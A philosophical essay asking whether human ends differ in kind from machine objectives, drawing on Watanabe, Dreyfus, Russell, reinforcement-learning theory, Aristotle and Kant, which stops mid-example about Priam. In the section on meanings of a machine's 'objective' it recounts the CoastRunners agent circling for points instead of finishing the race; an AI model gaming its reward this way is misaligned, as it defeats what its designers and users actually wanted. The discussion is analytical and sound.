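# Human ends and machine objectives: is there a difference in kind?

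## What does the argument claim?

In philosophy, an end is what an agent acts for. When someone saves money to buy a house, the house is the end and saving is the means. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked where ends come from and whether reason can judge them. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some have used these questions to distinguish people from computers. They argue that people set their own ends and change them as their lives change, while a machine pursues an objective that somebody gave it, and making it more intelligent only makes it better at pursuing that objective.

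The view has several sources. The information theorist Satosi Watanabe and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus stressed that human ends depend on the situation. Kant thought the power to set ends was distinctive of humanity, and Hans Jonas held that only living things have purposes of their own. More recently, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* that an autonomous agent must be able to generate, modify and rank its own goals, whereas present AI systems work within objectives that designers programmed beforehand. Rehak (2025) is blunter in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and that engineers first called machines "autonomous" only because the machines had become more flexible about means. Spiegel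 (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same contrast between externally defined and self-determined goals but doubts that it is absolute.

### The care worker and the delivery robot

Many ends are themselves means to something further. A house, for example, may be for the sake of a family. The chain stops at a final end, which an agent pursues for its own sake. A final end can also be a means, as when a person values her health both for itself and because it lets her work.

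Suppose a woman takes a job in a care home because it pays. Washing the patients and talking to them are means to the wage, and the wage is a means to the rent. A year later she has come to value the patients for their own sake. She sits with a frightened man after her shift, and she turns down a better-paid job in a warehouse. Her duties are the same and she still wants the wage, but the patients' wellbeing, which used to matter to her only as part of earning a living, is now one of her final ends.

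A delivery robot, meanwhile, meets a closed road and takes another street. Its software ranks routes by expected arrival time, and the closure moves the old route to the bottom of the ranking and another to the top. To an onlooker, the robot's behaviour changes more than the carer's did, but its standard for ranking routes stays the same, so this is flexibility about means in Rehak's sense.

The two examples make the difference vivid, but the comparison is uneven. A person who walks round a closed road does just what the robot does, and nobody concludes that she has no ends of her own. To show that machines can change only their means, one would have to examine machines in which more than the route could change. The human example has a difficulty too, because the carer never decided to value the patients but gradually came to do so. If setting an end means adopting it by one's own judgment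 or choice, her story clearly shows an end changing. It shows less clearly that she set one, though perhaps she did when she turned down the warehouse.

### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A machine acts on an objective that others have fixed.
2. People set their own ends and revise them as their circumstances change.
3. No gain in competence turns acting on a fixed objective into setting one's own ends.
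4. So people and machines differ in kind, meaning that no increase in a machine's competence would remove the difference.

The scope of the argument's conclusion depends on whether premise 1 describes today's machines or all machines. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2026) accept a qualified version of the premise, writing that "for now" humans "mostly" specify the goals. A passenger names the destination or an engineer names the coding task, and the system chooses only the sub-goals and plans. But they deny that agency requires having one's goals specified from outside, since agents in nature, including humans, form and modify their end goals as well as their plans. If premise 1 describes only today's products, it supports a conclusion only about them. To reach a conclusion about machines in general, a defender has to explain why the premise would be true of any machine.

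The usual description of the field does not provide that reason. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell calls it the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. This describes how researchers chose to build machines. He adds that machines, unlike people, are not *entitled* to pursue objectives of their own, which is a claim about how people ought to build them. Neither claim establishes that a machine could not have ends of its own. Russell comes much closer to what premise 1 requires when he remarks that a robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own, but he states this as a feature of the robots he proposes to build.

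*Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defends premise 3 more directly. Popa imagines a program that monitors a patient's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and picks a response to each, but all of this still serves its designers' goal of getting people to seek help. Popa argues that any goals a system sets for itself are sub-goals of the goals it was designed for. On this view, a more competent system would have more sub-goals, and better chosen ones, but they would still serve the same design goals.

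Premise 3 seems right if competence means skill at reaching a given objective. It is then close to true by definition, because getting better at reaching a target is different from choosing one. But philosophers of autonomy also use the word in a wider sense. Formosa and colleagues' "competency conditions" include the ability to reflect critically on one's values and to adopt ends after reflecting. If those are competences, a machine that acquired them would have become more competent and would also have begun to set its own ends. A defender of premise 3 then needs another reason to think that no machine could acquire them. *Fully Autonomous AI* identifies and then disputes the dominant reason in writing on long-term AI risk, which is that a rational agent would never change its final goal because the change would be bad for that goal.

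Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that making a machine more competent would not close the gap between human ends and machine objectives. A different kind of machine might still close it. The premises therefore don't support reading "difference in kind" to mean that no machine of any design could set its own ends.

### Context, source and revision

Premise 2 combines three claims. The context claim is that a person's ends depend on her situation. The source claim is that they originate in her. The revision claim is that she can change them. Writers often treat these claims as one. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, defines "strong autonomy" as the ability to set one's own goals and values, then describes a strongly autonomous agent as one that revises its policies when necessary. Each claim can hold without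 the others, though combining them is natural because all three seem to be true of most adults.

Russell's proposed replacement for the standard model is a machine that would fit its target to context. It begins unsure what people want and learns this from how they behave. It might work towards quiet evenings in one household and a full fridge in another, and its target would shift as it gathered evidence. But its designers supplied the rule that it should serve human preferences, and Russell's scheme makes no provision for the machine to drop that rule.

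Suppose a man vows at twenty, freely and after much thought, to win back the farm his father lost. Forty years later the land is under a reservoir, but he still holds to the plan and has lost the ability to revise it. The end is his own if any end is, even though it no longer fits his circumstances.

A daughter raised to take over the family shop, in a town where hardly anyone shops any more, is an example of revision alone. Her parents gave her this end, and it suits neither her nor the town. She has not yet thought about it, but she could give it up tomorrow if she did.

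Because the claims are separate in this way, evidence about one may not affect the others. A machine that adjusted its aims well to every situation would not be evidence against the source claim. If all human ends turned out to come from genes and parents, that would count against the source claim but might not affect the revision claim. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under strongly oppressive socialisation, since training imposes the systems' "values" on them. But nobody thinks people raised that way differ in kind from everyone else. Their case therefore depends on the revision claim, that the systems cannot critically revise what training imposed. This is also the claim most exposed to evidence about what new systems do.

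### Utility and reward

The machine half of the argument has its own vocabulary. A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, a reward is the number that the system receives after an action. Training pushes the system towards actions that bring in more of it over time. The standard quantity to maximise is the expected value of

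R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma, the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. In words: act so that the total of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less, comes out as large as possible on average. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 when it comes at the next step, 9 one step later and 8.1 a step after that. If γ is 0, nothing beyond the next step counts at all.

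The system controls its actions but not γ or the rule that produces the rewards. This division, which looks like a mathematical version of premise 1, is partly a convention. Researchers who use the formula treat the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task. The same convention applied to an animal would place its pleasures and pains outside the animal. Because the convention places rewards outside every system it describes, the formula cannot show that machines get their ends from outside and people do not.

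The formula may not capture ends at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the "reward hypothesis", that all goals and purposes can be thought of as the maximisation of a reward signal, as one of the field's dogmas. If the hypothesis were true, human ends would fit the formula as well as a robot's do, and the contrast would have to rest on where the rewards come from and whether the agent can change them.

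### Four things called the machine's objective

People who say that a machine's objective is fixed from outside may have any of four things in mind.

A machine's "objective" can mean its training objective, the standard a training procedure uses to adjust the system. In the first phase of a language model's training, this is roughly to predict the next piece of human text. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a model with only this training is not goal-directed, and that developers typically make it goal-directed afterwards by training it on instructions and human feedback.

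A reward is narrower than a training objective. It is a single number for a single action or result, while the objective also determines how rewards at different times add up, which can matter a great deal. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes experiments on transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that varied γ, the setting for how far ahead credit for an action reaches. With γ at 0, the trained models behaved much like a policy that looks one step ahead for useful information. As credit reached further, their behaviour moved towards that of a planner that takes the final outcome into account.

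The user's instruction, such as the address typed into the delivery robot, can change every few minutes without further training. Bruiger (2021), in *The Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes a command given to an agent from a goal the agent has, since the agent may or may not adopt the command as its own. But a chatbot that declines an instruction does not show that it has an end of its own, because its training may have given it another standard that outweighs the request.

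The last kind of goal is whatever the trained system has actually come to pursue. Nobody writes this goal down, so researchers have to infer it. The method in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes showing a language model how a system's answers change during training and asking which objectives the system appears to be optimising. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) looks inside the network and reports components whose output reveals the next step of a programming task before the model starts writing it. This is evidence about sub-goals, but it reveals little about what, if anything, the model pursues for its own sake. Some philosophers would not speak of goals without an internal representation of this sort, and some critics warn against reading true intentions into a system trained to mimic human language.

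One common argument fails because it uses "objective" in two of the four senses, first for the reward and then for the learned goal. The argument is that engineers choose the reward, so the machine's objective comes from the engineers, so what the machine pursues is the engineers' end. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes a case in which the two senses differ. Researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race, but it went round in circles, collecting a high score, and never finished.

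Other people certainly caused that agent's objective by choosing the score as the reward, but they did not choose the circling. If "fixed by others" in premise 1 means *caused* by others, the premise holds for the boat, but it may also hold for the carer and the shopkeepers' daughter, since other people helped cause their ends too. If it means *chosen* by others, the premise is false of what the boat ended up doing. A defender of the argument needs a reading that covers the machines but not the people.

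Nobody intended the agent to go in circles, but that does not show that the agent set itself an end. To set an end, an agent must judge or choose, and a high score earned by going in circles is no evidence that it did either.

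## Do human ends depend on context in a way that machine objectives cannot?

Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition (getting machines to sort things into kinds), wrote in 1965 that "a man has values while a machine has objectives". He thought that people have objectives too, but derive them from a system of values that is unspecific and close to emotion, while a robot has no such system behind its objectives and can evaluate things only by a table or a definite criterion. He allowed that a machine could weigh costs and benefits as a person does once somebody had fixed the utility and probability of each alternative, but he thought it could never access the source of those utilities.

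Watanabe had a mathematical reason for thinking that intelligence needs values. He argued that any two objects have as many predicates in common as any other two. Suppose the objects are a spoon, a fork and a bicycle, and any way of picking out some of the three counts as a predicate. The spoon and the fork share two predicates, one true of only those two and one true of all three objects. The spoon and the bicycle also share two, so by this count a spoon is no more like a fork than like a bicycle. People group the spoon with the fork because they give some predicates more weight than others, and Watanabe traced that weighting to their values.

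The argument shows that a machine needs some way of weighting predicates, but not why a programmer couldn't write the weights in a table. Dreyfus, who translated Watanabe's remark from French, made the same complaint about the whole contrast in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought Watanabe had noticed something real but failed to explain it. Watanabe hadn't ruled out that values are just vague objectives, and a programmer can represent a vague objective as a region on a scale. A thermostat set to a range of 19 to 22 degrees has a vaguer objective than one set to 20, but nobody would say it has values.

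### Concerns

Dreyfus thought the word "value" was misleading because it encourages us to think of a thing's value as one of its properties, like hardness or colour, which a programmer can add to a list. He preferred to speak of concerns, meaning what a person cares about, and he held that concerns determine which things she notices. He thought they differ from a table of objectives in three ways.

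A table must be specific before the machine starts work, whereas a person's concern becomes only as specific as the situation demands. For example, a host who wants her guests to enjoy the evening may form a view on how loud the music should be only when she learns that one of them has a headache. A program could handle the headache without a separate entry for it by following a general rule such as "minimise discomfort", but someone would still have to specify in advance how to measure discomfort and how to weigh it against enjoyment of the music.

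A concern also shapes a person's experience all the time, while a machine has to consult its table at set intervals to measure its progress and choose its next step. Dreyfus illustrates this with an example the philosopher Charles Taylor developed for him. A man betting on horses reads in the obituary column that a jockey's mother has died. Because he wants to pick a winner, he is already alert to anything that might go wrong in the race, so he sees at once that the death matters and bets against the favourite. A machine would retrieve the death along with every other fact about the jockey, such as his second cousin's election as dogcatcher in another city, and then have to check whether each fact affected the race. It would never finish unless it excluded some facts beforehand, and then it might exclude the one that mattered.

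The last difference concerns needs. Dreyfus held that a person who feels a need often doesn't know what the need is for until something satisfies it. A man falls in love with a particular woman. He did not need her before he met her, but now he does, and he sees his earlier life as one in which she was missing. Dreyfus called this a "creative discovery", a term he took from the philosopher Samuel Todes. The man neither compared the woman with a list of requirements nor arbitrarily decided to need her.

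When the man falls in love, he gains a final end that he lacked before, the kind of change Agnes Callard has since studied as aspiration. A sceptic could say that he needed companionship all along and that the woman is a means to it, but then he should be willing to exchange her for someone who was equally good company, and a man in love is not. The example is therefore good evidence that ends can depend on what happens to a person, though, like the carer's story, it is weaker evidence that people set their ends.

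Dreyfus went further and concluded that a digital machine cannot simulate an indefinite need, because it is always in some definite state. This doesn't follow, since a definite state can represent something indefinite. The letters in a note that reads "get something for supper" are definite, but the note doesn't specify what to get. A machine can likewise store an incomplete description of its target, or probabilities for many possible targets. Dreyfus would still need to argue that no digital machine could make such a target definite in the way that love does, and he doesn't. He also limited his conclusion to digital computers. He saw no reason in principle why people could not build an embodied artificial agent from components sufficiently like our own.

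### The last apple

Decision theorists argue that a utility function can represent human choices however much they depend on context. If the situation matters to a choice, they include it in the description of what the person chooses, and one function then covers every case.

The standard test is an example from Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*. A dinner guest looks at a fruit basket with one apple left in it. She would like the apple, but it would be rude to take the last one, so she takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Write x for taking nothing, y for taking the apple and z for taking the second apple. Then:

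- from {x, y} she chooses x;
- from {x, y, z} she chooses y.

No utility function u over these three options yields both choices, because the first requires u(x) > u(y) and the second requires the reverse. The guest has violated what economists call contraction consistency, which requires that if she chooses y from all three options, she still chooses it when z is removed.

Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that such examples omit features that are crucial to the choice. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while another remains are different outcomes, and once we describe them differently the conflict goes away:

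- u(take the last apple) = 0
- u(take nothing) = 1
- u(take an apple and leave one) = 2

The guest maximises this function whichever basket she faces. The same approach works for another of Sen's characters, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake.

This method works for anyone. We can list every set of options a person has ever faced, treat the same option in two different sets as two outcomes, and assign a utility of 1 to each outcome she chose and 0 to the rest. By this measure she has maximised her utility all her life, but so has a man who makes all his choices by rolling dice. Since the method fits every possible record of choices, we learn nothing about her from the fact that it fits hers.

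Neumann avoids this result by limiting descriptions to features that are relevant to the person's decision and stated without norms, so "the last apple" is allowed and "the rude choice" is not. But whoever writes the description then has to know which features matter to the guest. The number of apples matters to her, and the number of pips presumably doesn't. We know this because we know about manners, and we could not have learned it from the choices alone. Sen similarly concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The person writing the utility function therefore faces the same problem as the programmer in the horse-racing example, who had to know beforehand which facts would be relevant.

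However, the apple example is weaker evidence about *ends* than about choices. At both baskets, the guest wants to take fruit and be polite, and the number of apples determines only whether she can do both. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 restaurant example shows this more clearly. A customer choosing between chicken and steak orders the chicken, but switches to the steak when he learns that the restaurant also serves frog's legs, because a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook a steak. He wanted a good dinner throughout, and the longer menu was evidence about how to get one. A machine with a fixed objective could switch for the same reason. Supporting the context claim requires cases in which the end itself changes, as it does for the man in love.

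### Fitting and guiding

Someone who sides with Dreyfus can accept all the mathematics and still object that a function fitted to choices afterwards describes them without guiding them. The delivery robot looks up its expected arrival times, and it might take a different street if an engineer changed one of them. The guest didn't look up the numbers 0, 1 and 2. If an economist changed a number in the guest's utility function, the guest would behave as before and the function would be wrong.

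Human behaviour may not fit a utility function very well, unless we resort to treating every option in every set as a new outcome. A contributor to *Agency is not a natural kind*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the shortest possible description of a function that captured a person's actual behaviour would be at least about as long as the genome. In places no such function would exist, because people sometimes have no clear preference between two options and sometimes accept a series of bets that is certain to leave them worse off.

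The distinction between fitting and guiding separates people from the delivery robot, but not from machines in general. Consider an artificial neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Training changes the strengths of the connections until the network responds to situations in ways its designers reward. The designers can then stop calculating rewards, and the network will go on choosing as before. It need not contain or consult a table of objectives. An engineer could fit a utility function to its choices, as the economist did with the guest's, and that function too might only describe them. So human beings may have no utility function inside them, but the same may be true of many machines.

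### What Dreyfus conceded about neural networks

By contrast, the programs that Dreyfus attacked in 1972 manipulated symbols by formal rules, an approach that Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, calls symbolic AI. Its researchers all assumed that rules or definitions that hold regardless of context could express everything people understand.

Twenty years later, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) accepted that neural networks did not depend on this assumption. The designer of a network supplies examples of situations with the right responses, and the network adjusts itself to match them, so nobody has to write rules for the subject or work out a theory of it. Dreyfus cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud well enough for a native speaker to follow. Researchers trained it from several starting points, examined its inner units, and found no set of features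 that it had used each time.

Dreyfus was even more hopeful about reinforcement learning, because a system that learns from rewards does not need a teacher who knows the right answer. A backgammon program had reached the level of a good tournament player after hundreds of thousands of games against itself. He called the method "a small step in the right direction".

He still thought that networks would fail to generalise as people do. He tells a story in which the American army trained a network to recognise tanks hidden among trees. It did well until the researchers took new photographs and found that it had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because all the original tank pictures had been sunny. The story may be a legend, but the difficulty is real, and Watanabe raised it by counting predicates. "Contains a tank" and "has shadows" fitted the training pictures equally well, and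 it takes somebody with an interest in tanks to know which of them the network was meant to learn.

Relevance also remained a problem. A baseball manager with a computer full of statistics replaces a batter with one whose average is lower overall but higher in day games. The owner points out that the substitute does badly against left-handed pitchers, and today's pitcher is left-handed. More statistics will not settle their argument, because they disagree about which statistics to go by. Dreyfus saw a circle here, since one has to know what sort of situation it is to know which features are relevant, but has to pick out the relevant features to know what sort of situation it is.

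Dreyfus's objection about reward bears most directly on ends. In a game, the rules determine what counts as success. In ordinary life, a programmer would have to write a rule stating how satisfying each action was in each situation. Dreyfus argued that people neither have nor need such a rule, because their needs, desires and emotions give them a direct sense of what is appropriate. He concluded that a machine could learn to generalise as we do only if it shared enough of our concerns and structure, and he thought it very unlikely that anyone could build such a machine.

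### Context learned from data

Current language models get much of their context from human writing. In *Limits of Autonomy*, Bryson (2026) describes an AI "friend" as a foundation model derived from human culture, with guardrails that developers have designed and trained, and a memory of the particular user. She describes the guardrails as additional context that suppresses bad outputs. This change weakens some parts of the case against machines more than others.

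The objection that a machine's criteria must be specific in advance depended heavily on programs being written by hand. Nobody has to list what counts as tact at a funeral or a wedding if a model can learn the difference from how people write about both. Developers still supply a standard from outside when they decide which outputs are bad, but they don't have to write it as a rule. When they train a model on people's ratings of its answers, they use the raters' sense of what is appropriate, which Dreyfus thought no programmer could put into a formula, and they can do this even if the raters can't explain their ratings.

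When Dreyfus described a machine searching through its facts, he assumed that the facts were separate and that somebody had labelled them. A language model can be built without anyone labelling bereavement as relevant to horse racing. The model may connect the two because people who write about races have cared about such things, and their concerns have left traces in the text. If those traces are enough for a model to generalise much as people do, then Dreyfus was wrong to think that a learner must share our concerns to do so. This would not show that the model has concerns of its own, because it could identify everything that matters to a gambler while having nothing at stake in the race. Jonas built his case on a separate issue, whether anything can matter to a system without bodily needs.

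The argument about needs does not depend on programs being written by hand, though reinforcement learning brings machines closer to the human case. A system that learns from rewards starts without a list of good actions and finds out by trial which ones are rewarded, much as the man in love discovered what he needed. But the system's discovery leaves the rule that produces the rewards unchanged, and if training continues and another action starts to bring more reward, the system will tend to switch to it. The man's discovery changed what would satisfy him from then on, so he would not leave the woman for someone who better fitted what he had wanted before. To match him, a machine would have to treat what it learned as a standard in its own right and keep applying it even when the original reward favoured something else. Learning from data does not rule this out, and it would take experiments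 to establish whether it happens in present language models.

### A machine that is unsure of its objective

One might instead design a machine whose target is indefinite from the start. Russell, a leading figure in the field, argues that engineers will find fixed objectives less and less workable in the real world because objectives are so hard to specify completely and correctly. His argument is close to the old complaint about tables. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he proposes a machine that learns what people want from their behaviour and whose only objective is to realise those preferences as fully as possible.

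The uncertainty changes how the machine acts. Suppose a gardening robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would like the hedge removed and a 40 per cent chance that she would hate it. Count the good result as 10, the bad one as −10 and an untouched hedge as 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- removing the hedge now: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- leaving it alone: 0
- asking, and removing it only if she agrees: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

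So the robot asks. If it were certain that she wanted the hedge removed, acting and asking would both be worth 10, and it would have no reason to ask. The calculation assumes that asking has no downside and that the owner knows what she wants. On the same assumptions, an uncertain machine has a reason to let people switch it off, since it expects them to do so only when it is about to make a mistake.

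All the numbers in the example measure how far the owner gets what she prefers. Her answer can raise the 60 per cent to 100 or reduce it to nothing, but it cannot give the robot a goal other than satisfying her preferences. Russell's design therefore fixes both that standard and the rule that human behaviour is the evidence of human preferences. The robot resembles the restaurant customer, who used the menu to find out how to get the good dinner he already wanted.

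Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, regard this as progress, because the machine at least reasons about which ends to pursue. They object that it does so only by asking what people want. If people wanted something pointless, the machine would help them get it without considering whether it was worth wanting. Wright and Sparks would like machines to respond to reasons for adopting one end over another, though they do not claim that a machine could have the freedom Kant thought autonomy requires. They propose research, not a working system, so their paper does not prove that such a machine is possible. But it identifies the fixed standard as a choice Russell made, and for a good reason, since he wants people to stay in control.

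The robot counts as having one fixed objective because a single description, "whatever its owner prefers", covers every target it adopts, and perhaps a single description covers all of a person's ends too. The man in love and the carer who came to value her patients might both have wanted a good life from the beginning, and learned from experience what a good life would contain. If so, their ends changed only in the way that the robot's targets do. But it is not enough for the description to fit, since we have seen how easily one can be made to fit. The robot's standard also determines what the robot treats as evidence and when it stops to ask. A person has a fixed end in the same sense only if her idea of a good life guides what she comes to want.

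## Is happiness a final end, and is it like a machine's objective?

Aristotle thought that people have an idea of a good life that guides what they want. He called this life *eudaimonia*, which is usually translated as "happiness", although it isn't a feeling. Ackrill (1980), in *Aristotle on Eudaimonia*, suggests "the best possible life" as a closer translation, which explains why everyone agrees that they want *eudaimonia* but few agree on what it is. If Aristotle is right that *eudaimonia* is everyone's final end, people may have a fixed objective.

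### The most final end

Aristotle begins *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I* by describing how one activity serves another. A bridle-maker works for riders, and cavalry riders serve a general, who wants victory. Aristotle argues that if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and their desire would be "empty and vain", so they must want something for its own sake.

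This shows that each chain stops somewhere, but not that they all stop at the same place. Two people can have different final ends, and one person can have several. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, thinks we need not read Aristotle as claiming to have proved more than this. Aristotle needs further arguments to single out happiness, and he gives two.

One argument ranks ends by how final they are. We want wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things. We want honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for themselves, since we would choose them even if nothing came of them, but we also want them because we think they will make us happy. Nobody wants happiness for the sake of anything else, so it is the most final end.

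Aristotle also requires the final end to be self-sufficient, meaning that it makes life desirable and lacking in nothing even without anything else. He has in mind a life among family, friends and fellow citizens, not a solitary one. He adds that happiness is not one good among others. If it were, happiness plus some small good would be more desirable than happiness alone, and happiness would not be the most desirable thing of all.

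Aristotle admits that calling happiness the chief good "seems a platitude". People agree on the word but disagree about what it refers to, and even the same man may say that happiness is health when he is ill and wealth when he is poor. To make the idea more specific, Aristotle asks whether human beings have a function, as a flute-player or an eye does. He sets aside growth, which people share with plants, and perception, which they share with horses and oxen, leaving activity that involves reason. A good lyre-player is one who plays the lyre well, so a good human being is one who carries out this activity well. He concludes that the human good is activity in accordance with virtue, meaning excellence, over a complete life.

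Hardie objects that nobody designed human beings for a purpose, so their function can only mean what distinguishes them from other animals. That is a weak guide to how they should live. For example, as far as we know, only human beings forge banknotes, but forgery is not part of the human good.

### One activity or many goods

Aristotle adds that if there are several virtues, the human good is activity in accordance with "the best and most complete" of them. In the last book of the *Ethics* he argues that contemplation, or theoretical thinking, is the highest human activity, which raises the question of whether happiness is contemplation alone.

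Hardie distinguished dominant ends from inclusive ones, and later readers have used this distinction to debate the question. A *dominant* end is the object of one ruling desire, such as money, fame or science, to which a person subordinates everything else. An *inclusive* end is a plan for achieving many different aims together as fully as possible. Hardie thought that Aristotle sometimes glimpsed the inclusive idea but explicitly took the supreme end to be a dominant one, philosophy. Hardie thought this view mistaken, because a man who gained one thing he wanted and lost all the rest would have given up too much, even for philosophy.

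Ackrill defends an inclusive reading of Aristotle, on which happiness is the most final end because it includes all the final ends. Aristotle says that we want pleasure and virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness. This fits the inclusive reading because a part can be for the sake of a whole without being a means to it. Someone who sings the second verse of a song sings it for the sake of the song, yet the verse doesn't bring the song about, and she may love the verse for itself. Ackrill also argues that the function argument supports only the conclusion that happiness involves all the virtues. Aristotle draws that conclusion in his other main work on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he describes complete virtue as a whole and the individual virtues as its parts. In the *Rhetoric*, he also writes that everyone aims at "happiness and its constituents".

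The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics* takes the opposing view. On its reading, happiness consists in virtuous activity, and people seek health, wealth and other resources because these promote well-being, not because well-being consists in them. A person who loses his friends or his children is less happy because he has fewer chances to act well. Book I gives this reading some support. After defining happiness as virtuous activity, Aristotle says that some of the remaining goods are conditions for happiness and that others are useful as instruments, but he doesn't call them parts of it.

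The inclusive reading more easily explains why nothing could improve on happiness, while the rival reading better fits the remark about instruments. The comparison with machines depends less on what Aristotle meant than on which account is true of people, and on that question Hardie's argument about price is hard to answer. He thought that few people have a single ruling aim, though he mentions Disraeli's political ambition and Henry James's devotion to the novel as possible examples.

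A dominant end works much like a machine's objective, since a person who had one could rank every option by how much contemplation, or money, it would bring her. A person with an inclusive end has to decide which of her aims matter more, and how far one may displace another, before she can rank her options. Hardie noticed that these decisions take thought, and that Aristotle left no room for it when he wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends.

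### An end that nobody can define

Kant also thought that happiness was everyone's end, but he had a different idea of what it was. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he compares the instructions a doctor needs to cure a patient with those a poisoner needs to kill one. Both are rules of skill, which apply only to people who have the relevant end, but advice about happiness applies to everyone, because we can safely assume that every human being aims at happiness by "a natural necessity".

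Yet Kant thinks nobody can say exactly what this aim consists of. If we could, advice about happiness would be as binding as the rule for bisecting a line, because anyone who fully wills a result must also will the steps that produce it. But happiness is a maximum of well-being, now and in every future condition, and we know its ingredients only from experience. A man who seeks wealth may bring worry and envy on himself. If he seeks knowledge, he may only see more clearly the evils he can't avoid. He may be miserable throughout a long life, and in good health he may fall into excesses that a weaker body would have prevented. He would have to be omniscient to be certain what would make him happy. Kant concludes that happiness is an ideal "not of reason but of imagination", and that we have to make do with counsels, such as to eat sensibly and be polite, which usually promote well-being.

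A person might be unable to say what happiness is for two reasons. He may know what he wants his life to be like but not which choices will produce it. Or he may not have settled what he wants, so that even with full descriptions of two possible lives, he would be unsure which was happier. Kant's examples are mostly of the first problem, which omniscience would solve. But Kant also says that a person can't state, consistently with himself, what he really wants. This suggests the second problem, which more information about consequences would not be enough to solve.

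### Choice and definiteness

Happiness, as Aristotle or Kant describes it, can be compared with a reward or a utility function. Nobody chooses to have happiness as an end. Kant says so explicitly, and it is hard to imagine someone considering whether to live well and then deciding to. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, which Hardie quotes, Aristotle does urge people to choose a definite aim for the good life, such as honour, wealth or culture, but they can follow this advice only because they already want to live well.

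A learning system doesn't choose its rewards either. But an engineer selects a reward for some purpose of her own, whereas on Hardie's view nobody had a purpose in giving us our wish for happiness. That makes the wish less like an order from somebody else, though we still don't choose it.

Happiness and a machine's objective seem to differ more in how definite they are. A reinforcement learner receives a particular number after each action, while a person receives nothing that settles how happy her life is. But a system can have a definite reward and lack the information needed to earn it, and Russell's gardening robot even lacked information about whether its target included the hedge. If Kant's problem is that people do not know the consequences of their actions, the robot has the same problem. Happiness is less definite than the robot's objective only if people have not settled what they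 want. The robot's designers assume that its owner has preferences for it to discover, but when a person asks what would make her own life happy, there may not yet be an answer.

### Can one number represent happiness?

Third, a utility function or a total reward measures outcomes with a single number, but people who want friendship, knowledge and a quiet life do not obviously want more of one thing.

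The reward hypothesis, which Abel and colleagues called a dogma, treats every goal as maximising a single expected total of reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. The hypothesis is easily made true if the goal is simply to behave in a certain way. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), a designer can then give a reward of +1 for each action that fits the behaviour and −1 for each that doesn't. This is as uninformative as assigning a utility of 1 to whatever a person chose.

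Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when a more demanding version holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They then prove that rewards can reproduce these preferences if, and only if, the preferences meet five conditions:

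1. *Completeness.* Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. *Transitivity.* If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence.* Someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to a toss of the same coin for a banana or chocolate.
4. *Continuity.* If A is better than B and B is better than C, there are odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
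5. *Temporal γ-indifference.* Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ, a number from 0 to 1 that may depend on the event.

The first four come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function over whole histories. The fifth makes it possible to break that utility into rewards that each depend only on the latest event. If t is an event and h is the history that follows it, then

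utility of t followed by h = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h

where r(t) is the reward for t.

The fifth condition rules out some ordinary wishes. Suppose a retired man likes to walk one day and swim the next. He prefers walking and then swimming to walking twice, so a swim must have a higher reward than a walk. But he also prefers swimming and then walking to swimming twice, which requires the opposite, so no pair of rewards for walking and swimming fits his preferences. Bowling and colleagues discuss a case with this structure and note that describing the present state more fully can resolve it. If the man's state includes what he did yesterday, a designer can reward a swim after a walk and a walk after a swim. Neumann dealt with the last apple on the table in much the same way.

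Lives have a shape too. Aristotle denies that anyone would call Priam happy, the king of Troy who prospered for most of his life and ended it in misery. Let a good year be worth 1 and a bad year −1, with the same γ for both. Then

- a good year followed by a bad one is worth 1 − γ
- a bad year followed by a good one is worth −1 + γ

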